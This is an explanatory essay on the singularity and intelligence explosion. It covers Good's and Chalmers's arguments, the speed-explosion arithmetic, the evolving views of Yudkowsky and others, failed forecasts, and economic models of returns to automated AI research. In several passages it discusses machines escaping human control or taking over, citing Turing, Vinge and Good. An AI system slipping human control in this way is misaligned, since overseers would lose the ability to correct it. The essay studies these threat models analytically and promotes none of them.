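# The Singularity as a sudden intelligence explosion, and whether social institutions could prevent it

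## What is the Singularity, and what would make it sudden?

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothesised point at which runaway growth takes machine intelligence beyond the human level and ordinary expectations about the future fail. The usual account of how this might happen is an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one, so that capability rises ever faster. The eventual result would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

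The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it circulated mostly in science fiction, internet forums and popular books. Ord (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that leading AI companies now talk more and more about having an AI system design and build its successor, which they hope and fear could radically speed up progress. Whether laws, treaties or politics could stop such a process depends partly on how fast it would run, and therefore on what people mean by "sudden".

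### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

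The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained in *The Singularity* why the process should repeat. If the best machine that humans can design is more intelligent than they are, it is also a better designer. It can therefore design a machine better than any that humans can design, and so better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

People often read too much into this argument. It implies that each machine will be better than the last, but it doesn't specify how much better or limit how long the work takes. For example, if successive generations scored 100, 110, 115 and 117.5, and the gains kept halving, every generation would improve but the scores would never pass 120.

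Three years earlier, Good (1962) had described the process more concretely in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good proposed starting with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only slightly more than that. Its makers would educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at that stage, defining the word in a footnote as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition compares the development with past science and does not require anything to become infinite. Good guessed that it would happen in 1978.

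### What the word covers

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or not smooth, often because its value grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. The term entered this subject through the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after his death, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with him about how technology kept speeding up and changing the way people live. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue as we know it. This is Ulam's summary of a talk between friends, and it does not mention machines that design machines.

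In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) defined the Singularity by its cause, the technological creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Those entities would then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, but insisted that superhuman intellect was the essence of the Singularity. AI was only one possible route. Large networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge expected an "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and said he would be surprised if the first superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

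In 2010, Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The core sense lies between these and means an intelligence explosion through Good's feedback loop, whether or not speed and intelligence ever become infinite. Most of the serious argument is about the core sense, and such an explosion can be surprisingly slow. Chalmers divides it into a step from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, and a further step to superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each step comes "soon after" the one before, by which he means within decades. He thinks "within years" would be a reasonable guess, but his argument does not require it.

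Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew a different map in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). It separates schools of thought by what each one claims:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the pace of the future | Progress follows smooth curves, so one can forecast when AI will arrive |
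| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything that comes after them |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds are better at making minds smarter | The loop surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims contradict each other. Anyone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both of the other schools. One holds that such forecasts are impossible, and the other that the old trend will give way to a much faster one. Yudkowsky complained of writers who mix the three into "Singularity paste". The intelligence explosion matters most for the question of prevention because it describes a mechanism that a law can at least try to interrupt.

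### Four years to infinity

Good's argument has no clock in it. A second argument, the speed explosion, supplies one. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years because human engineers put in two years of work. Now let AI at the human level take over the engineering, and let it run on the computers it improves. After two years the machines run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

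2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 16 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | about 1,000 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | about 1 million times |

When Yudkowsky published this version in 1996, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) immediately objected on a mailing list that computer power does not equal smartness, and that someone still had to show why computer power would double every two *subjective* years. Both objections have lasted. Ord points out that the historical doublings took growing amounts of labour and capital, so assuming a fixed two years of work per doubling is generous.

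Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had made a more careful calculation a decade earlier. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that the pace of improvement grows with the size of the computer science community, including its artificial members. How soon the model reaches infinity depends on spending. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community, it takes 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that one in science usually means the equations are breaking down. But he thought growth of at least a hundredfold within the 11 years was very likely.

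Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent. Vinge illustrates the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might not reach one human insight even in a thousand years of thought. Chalmers also describes how the two explosions could combine. If each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. By the twentieth generation, though, the machines think a million times faster and are less than seven times as intelligent. The example assumes a scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" is meaningful, and there is no agreed scale.

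Physics rules out an infinite rise in computing speed. A computer needs energy to flip a bit, and the faster the flip, the more energy it needs. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd uses this to show that a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. For the entire energy of one kilogram of matter, given by *E* = *mc*², the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Computers at the time performed about 10¹⁰. A computer is unlikely to reach the limit, because it would have to convert all its mass into energy and keep the result under control, which Lloyd compares to controlling a thermonuclear explosion. But the gap is forty orders of magnitude, so an intelligence explosion could cover a small fraction of it and still leave human thought far behind. Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that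 present computers are so far below the physical limits that a finite rise could reasonably be considered a singularity.

A nearer obstacle is the time needed for one trip round the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time. He shows that growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks quickly to zero. The last row of the table requires a new generation of computers in two minutes, and no factory works that fast. If no doubling can take less than three months, the explosion follows the table as far as its fourth row and then settles into a doubling every three months, or sixteenfold growth a year. Growth at that rate would not reach infinity, but it would still be hard to live with.

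The loop's minimum length depends on what is being improved. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. Better software needs only a new round of training, while more chip production needs new factories, so an explosion through software alone would be the most sudden. It would also be limited to roughly the compute already in place, meaning the calculation available for training and running AI systems, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The loop runs mainly inside frontier developers, the companies training the most capable AI models of their time, and Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times. When AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Ord also uses the term for cases where humans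 still do almost everything, so a company's announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun may not mean that AI is doing most of the work.

### Steep without a break

People who expect a sudden rise often call it a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* counts an advance as a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress well above the earlier trend. This is the usual meaning in arguments about AI, whereas in mathematics the word means a break in a curve. The size of the jump is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. Computer chess jumped by a bit over five years' worth of progress in 2007. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found ten events in the history of technology that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure.

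The speed explosion shows how much the two meanings can differ. All the figures in its table lie on a smooth curve, with no jumps before *t* = 4, where speed after *t* years is 4/(4 − *t*) times the starting speed. But the machines complete ten doublings in less than four years, which would have taken twenty years at the old rate of one doubling every two years. Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on which trend one extends, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgement to choose the trend.

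A continuous takeoff can still be very fast. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts what he calls a slow takeoff but also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, because his slow takeoff follows a continuous curve that eventually becomes extremely steep. Even progress at a constant rate could be too fast for lawmakers. Ord considers AI research running at a constant ten times its former pace, which would deliver a decade of progress every year. A law that took three years to draft and pass would then be out of date by thirty years of progress at the old pace when it came into force. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) used a similar threshold in its survey question about an intelligence explosion, which described technological progress of all kinds becoming more than ten times faster in under five years.

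### Sudden, large, out of control

Writers often describe suddenness, size and loss of control together, as Vinge does in "runaway beyond any hope of control", but each can occur without the others. Chalmers's version, with decades between steps, is large but not sudden. An explosion could also be sudden but modest in size, because it could stop well below the physical limit. Ord lists several lower limits, including those of current algorithms, gaps in the training data and flaws inherited from the AI that started the process.

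Whether people could control such a machine is a separate question. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and in 1962 he had wanted a single such machine under the United Nations. Vinge found this naive, since such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reproduces a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing had already reasoned from superior ability to control. He supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and inferred that people should expect them to take control at some stage. That inference could fail if the machines were docile in the way Good described.

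Even if machines were perfectly obedient, the speed of the technological change they brought could overwhelm a society. Solomonoff asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, fission power, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year. He added that governments have not done very well with nuclear energy, despite having had decades to think about it.

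Suddenness matters most to anyone hoping to prevent an intelligence explosion because it determines when they would have to act. Societies usually regulate a technology after it has done some damage. Ord warns that larger jumps between one model and the next would remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. In that case, the rules would have to be in place before the harm occurred. Chalmers's argument leaves room for such rules because its conclusion holds only in the absence of "defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Defeaters include nuclear war, loss of interest and deliberate prevention, though Vinge argued in 1993 that no government could make prevention work.

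## Who promoted the idea, and what did they want done about it?

The people who spread the idea of an intelligence explosion have never agreed on what to do about it. Some wanted to speed it up, and others wanted to steer it. The best-known campaigner started out as one of its most impatient supporters and now wants governments to stop it.

### From Good to Vinge

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended. Muehlhauser traces the call for machines with human-friendly goals to a paper that Good wrote in 1959. Vinge (1993), in *What is the Singularity?*, a fuller text of his symposium paper, says that Good also proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you.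 Vinge called the idea wonderful but said that most of his friends didn't believe it.

Good later changed his mind about the need to hurry. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, in a 1998 autobiographical note, suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". By then he thought international competition would make it impossible to keep the machines from taking over.

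Solomonoff's 1985 calculation gave intervals rather than a calendar year, and he worried about whether society could absorb the result. The roboticist Hans Moravec did give years, which he based on hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), he used the retina, which neuroscientists understand unusually well, to estimate that the whole brain performs about ten trillion operations a second. He calculated that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that figure before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

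Moravec has a reputation for having predicted human-level AI in 2010. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gave that forecast to an "imaginary Moravec" in a dialogue, and readers who went back to Moravec's book, *Mind Children*, pointed out in the comments that the 2010 date was for the hardware. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, took the book to mean that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, by 2038. Moravec welcomed the prospect because he regarded the machines as humanity's offspring, as the book's title suggests.

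Vinge relied on the same hardware trend. At a 1992 workshop he describes, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, though a minority thought computers might be ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge gave specific dates, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years. He also wrote that he could be wrong if hardware progress leveled off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work.

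Vinge thought prevention was hopeless, but he wrote that people could still choose the initial conditions, just as small things start even the largest avalanche. He favored "intelligence amplification", which meant using computers to enhance human minds instead of building separate artificial ones. For example, he suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. He had hoped this approach would be clearly safer but conceded that it wasn't, since amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Though optimistic about technology, he would have been more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

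### Kurzweil's curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. For the second date, he extrapolated the growth of computing, projecting that the hardware produced each year would match the combined capacity of all living human brains by the early 2030s and have about a billion times that capacity by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* questions why the first milestone would leave the world more or less intact if the second is supposed to transform it.

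Kurzweil welcomed the Singularity as a merger between people and machines, and he opposed the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky objected from the audience that machines thinking thousands of times faster than people should break the old trend in computing. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because AI would speed up research. Yudkowsky, who recounts the exchange in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thought this reversed cause and effect, since human minds working at human speed had produced the trend.

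In a 2016 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky doubted that a merger of humans and machines would produce the first superhuman minds. He compared it to fitting a horse with a robotic exoskeleton when a car would be faster. He also rejected Kurzweil's optimism, because he thought good outcomes were possible only through hard work that the key people might have no immediate incentive to do.

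### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky had once been less cautious than Kurzweil. He was seventeen when he announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* on a mailing list. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, said it contained the "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In the essay, he calculated a date of 2021 for the Singularity from current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the next sentence: "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." The earliest copy that a commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find dates from 2000, so the 2021 date may come from a revision.

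He had an argument for the haste, which he later took apart in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and *V* the value of some action if it does. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero. The expected value of the action is then

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × *V*

The young Yudkowsky argued that if life is meaningless, no option is better than another, so one may ignore that possibility and act as though life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, but he thought a superintelligence could, so people should build one. If someone objected that it might wipe out humanity, he would reply that either this was the right thing to do or nothing was right, in which case the objector had no grounds for complaint.

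Yudkowsky's mistake lay more in his assumption that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what humans mean by "right" and feel bound to do it than in the arithmetic. In December 1998 a correspondent suggested making sure that superintelligences would be kind to people. Yudkowsky answered that this would be as immoral as "torturing little children to death", because it meant imposing human guesses on a better judge of what is right.

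In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a project to bring about the Singularity, centred on building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed people. He set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, because he wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. He believed nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race.

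The plan also called for supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the regulations if they passed. Some laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. Yudkowsky thought a complete and enforceable ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. Vinge had warned that forbidding such work would only ensure that someone else did it first, and Yudkowsky was offering to do it. The Singularity Institute, which he helped found in July 2000, was originally meant to get the seed AI built.

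### From safe design to a worldwide halt

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes looking back in late 2002 at his designs from 1997 and concluding that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have killed everyone. He had believed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would follow and would be too intelligent to go wrong. He now saw that even the best project in the field could destroy the world, because being better than the others would not make it safe. This also weakened the case for racing. Developers often argue that if they pause to work on safety, a less careful rival will win. Yudkowsky had made this argument himself, but he came to think that the people making it feared losing to a rival far more vividly than they feared their own mistakes.

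Yudkowsky still wanted to build superintelligence, but the task became designing "Friendly AI", whose goals people could trust. The institute brought the worry to a wider public through the Singularity Summits, conferences it ran from 2006 to 2012 where both Kurzweil's optimists and Yudkowsky's worriers spoke. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same concern respectable in universities. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky, discussed how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a large audience. Bostrom wanted to change the order in which technologies arrive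 by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

As late as 2016, Yudkowsky shared Vinge's view of prohibition. He told Horgan he could think of no reasonable law that would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". When Horgan asked what he would do as King of the World, Yudkowsky imagined gathering researchers on an island, paying them like hedge-fund staff, and letting them work on AI without publishing anything dangerous.

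His institute, MIRI, now campaigns for such a delay. In 2023 it set out to get the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, wrote that the objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to the public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

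Yudkowsky expected superintelligence throughout, but in 2002 he changed his mind about what goals it would have. MIRI explained the later change in its newsletter. It had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. It was more hopeful because politicians and the public had begun to discuss extinction. Those discussions are a reason to think governments might try to stop AI, but they do little to show that governments would succeed. Computers are at least as common as they were in 2016, so Yudkowsky's old objection still needs an answer, and MIRI has tried to answer it by drafting a treaty.

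### How the dates have fared

| Forecaster | Forecast | Years ahead | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | "Explosive" development in 1978 | 16 | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | 35 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Machines surpass people in every important way by 2038 | 50 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 12 to 37 | Open |
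| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity in 2021 | 25 | Failed, and disowned |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | 35 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Seed AI reaches superintelligence in 2020 | 21 | Failed, and disowned |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, Singularity in 2045 | 24 and 40 | Open |

Every forecast in the table whose deadline has passed has failed. Good attached a probability to his 1965 forecast, so the miss counts less against him than it would if he had made a flat prediction. The failures don't refute the feedback argument, which doesn't depend on a date, but they are evidence against predicting dates from hardware trends. The supercomputers Moravec predicted arrived on time, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

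Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person with the same name. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute they would need at each level of knowledge. Only the available compute has a reliable graph. Carl Shulman, a researcher who replied beneath the post, thought this understated the importance of hardware. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few, and on his reading of the evidence, hardware had contributed more to progress than software. If he is right, a compute graph is a rough guide to AI progress, but it still doesn't show how much compute is needed to reach human ability.

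Critics sometimes make Yudkowsky's record look worse than it is. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* says he claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In the original passage, which *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reproduces, he gives 2010 as his guess for when nanotechnology would arrive, which was also wrong but less sensational.

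### Enthusiasm from the companies

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, moved in roughly the opposite direction to Yudkowsky. In 2015, before he co-founded the company, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and described AI's help with AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He wanted developers first to get AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term (the alignment problem), and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

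Altman describes a singularity that happens gradually, with people getting used to each step. This is much closer to Kurzweil's smooth curves than to Vinge's runaway "in the blink of an eye", and it would give legislators more time to act.

### Ideology, religion or sales talk

Horgan has called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more detailed case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the pursuit of human-level AI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism, and those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps AI developers avoid accountability. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system with no defined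 purpose, so engineers should build systems for specific tasks.

Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Whether a self-improving AI would take off or fizzle out depends on facts about algorithms. Some people would find the idea a comforting escape in either case, so the fact that such people exist is only weak evidence about the outcome. Yudkowsky compared the question to whether there are goblins in a closet, which one has to settle by opening it and looking.

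The charge of religion fairly describes the movement's early years. A seventeen-year-old offered the Singularity as the meaning of life, and he later said he had believed the future was indestructible. Vinge thought immortality might be achievable. But religion is too flexible to explain why people believe in an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's hopes look like a promise of heaven, while The Spectator calls Yudkowsky "the leading prophet of AI doom". If hope and dread both count as signs of faith, it is hard to see what a non-religious belief in superintelligence would look like. Gebru and Torres's point about testing would hold even if every AI developer had impeccable motives, so the reply about psychoanalysis doesn't answer it.

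The accusation of marketing fits some promoters better than others. *The Plan to Singularity* included a strategy for spreading the right "memes" to internet tycoons and programmers, in the hope that politicians would not interfere. A company that needs investors has an obvious reason to announce that its product will transform the world. A campaign to shut down the industry is harder to see as advertising for it. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported that it did not know how many funders of its technical research would pay for the new campaign. It also thought the simpler message might be easier to raise money for, so the change of strategy wasn't clearly a financial sacrifice.

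A more general reply is that an argument does not fail because of who makes it. The Guardian's reviewer accepted this, writing that one can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger "and still be right". The reply works for Good's reasoning, which anyone can check step by step. It is much weaker for a date or a probability that rests on the forecaster's judgement, because the listener is then relying on the person, and a record of failed dates or a financial interest becomes relevant. The same applies when a company announces that AI is now speeding up its own research, since outsiders cannot check the claim unless the company lets them.

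## Can self-improvement cause a sudden jump?

Chalmers wrote out Good's reasoning as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejects it has to name the step that fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
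3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++, though each line holds only "absent defeaters".

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. The extension premise depends on how people build the AI, because some methods can't go past the human level. Chalmers's example is reproduction, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Similarly, emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make the emulation more intelligent than the original. But machine learning, the method behind today's AI, can be extended because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

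A critic could accept both premises and still expect no explosion, because AI+ might be only slightly better than the best human. The argument therefore also depends on the amplification premise. Chalmers supports it with a chain of machines, each building a successor better than itself by at least some fixed proportion δ. If δ is 10 per cent and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the chain needs 49 steps.

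The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition excludes such a series, because every step must be at least δ. He is right about the definition, but he still needs a reason to believe that each machine can make a step that large. He relies on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the "most crucial assumption" in the argument.

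As brief evidence for it, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when researchers had not yet used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence differs from design ability.

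Chalmers answers the point about design ability by saying that the argument works for any capacity that increases the ability to create more of itself, such as programming skill, provided that other abilities people care about rise with it. But he has no good answer to the complaint about a single observation, because whether self-improvement continues depends on rates, which an anecdote about Turing can't establish.

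### The feedback loop as an equation

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for such rates, and Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply it to AI. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of computers can do, and let *R* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*ᵃ × *A*⁻ᵇ

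Here *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much adding effort helps. It is normally below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and, as Davidson and Houlden point out, some work can't be sped up by adding people. The exponent *b* measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as the software gets better.

While humans do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI does it, better software means more or better researchers on the same computers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*ᵃ⁻ᵇ. Growth speeds up as the software improves if *a* is larger than *b*, and slows down if *a* is smaller. An explosion therefore requires the ratio *a*/*b*, called the returns to research and usually written *r*, to be above 1. When effort and software both grow steadily, *r* is the number of times software doubles for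 each doubling of effort.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine AI systems that each write one research paper a month to show how self-improvement could either slow down or explode. They start with one system and assume that two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, those doublings take three months and then four and a half, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it is over in a month and a half, and later doublings keep getting shorter, so that infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of the workforce in the first case and rises by only half in the second.

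The same arithmetic works for any starting speed. If the first doubling takes four months, for example, each later doubling still takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before it.

| *a* − *b* | Each doubling takes | Software after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times the last | 68 times better | — | — | Diverges after about 14 months |
| 0.1 | 0.93 times the last | 9 times | 170 times | 12 million times | Diverges after about 5 years |
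| 0 | as long as the last | 8 times | 64 times | about 4,100 times | Steady exponential growth |
| −0.15 | 1.11 times the last | 7 times | 29 times | 270 times | Keeps slowing, with no explosion |

Each date of divergence is the sum of a shrinking series, as in the speed explosion. When *a* − *b* is 0.5, the total is 4/(1 − 0.71), or about 14 months. As with Solomonoff's infinity, the date shows only that the equation must have stopped applying by then.

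The table shows why an explosion could be hard to spot early. After one year, software is 9 times better in the slow explosion and 7 times better in the fizzle, and measurements of AI progress are far too imprecise to tell those apart. By the fourth year, the two differ by a factor of more than 40,000.

Knowing *r* would not be enough to predict the speed either. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, *r* is 2 and the model diverges in 14 months. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, *r* is still 2, but the model takes five years to diverge.

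### What the returns seem to be

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency under human researchers by the growth rate of their research effort. Eth and Davidson gathered several such estimates, most of them from the research group Epoch AI. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch compared this trend with the number of people publishing in the field and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

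Eth and Davidson raised their overall figure to allow for gains that efficiency data don't measure, such as those from fine-tuning a finished model or giving it tools. Their best guess was between 1 and 4, though they chose the size of the adjustment largely by judgement. Five months later, Davidson and Houlden's median estimate was 1.2, after allowing for limited compute.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate. Tadepalli objects that the usual model's way of adding up researchers implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute gets done on those tasks. In this model, an explosion needs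 returns above 1 on both. If capability lags, humans doing the remaining tasks limit the overall pace, and if efficiency lags, a fixed stock of computers has less compute for each task as the list of tasks grows.

Capability passes comfortably, with estimated returns of 3.45, but efficiency barely passes. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, or 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of staff. Lowering that ratio by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion in the model. Across 200,000 simulations with varying inputs, 49 per cent produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability, since it is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

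| Source | What it covers | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI software as a whole | — | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, allowing for limited compute | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Computer vision, 2025 estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Epoch AI | Language models, 2025 estimate | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
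| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the estimate for language models has a range wholly above 1, and language models are the most relevant field in the table, so this estimate should carry some weight. But Ho and Whitfill, who produced it, argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind such estimates are shakier than most people realise.

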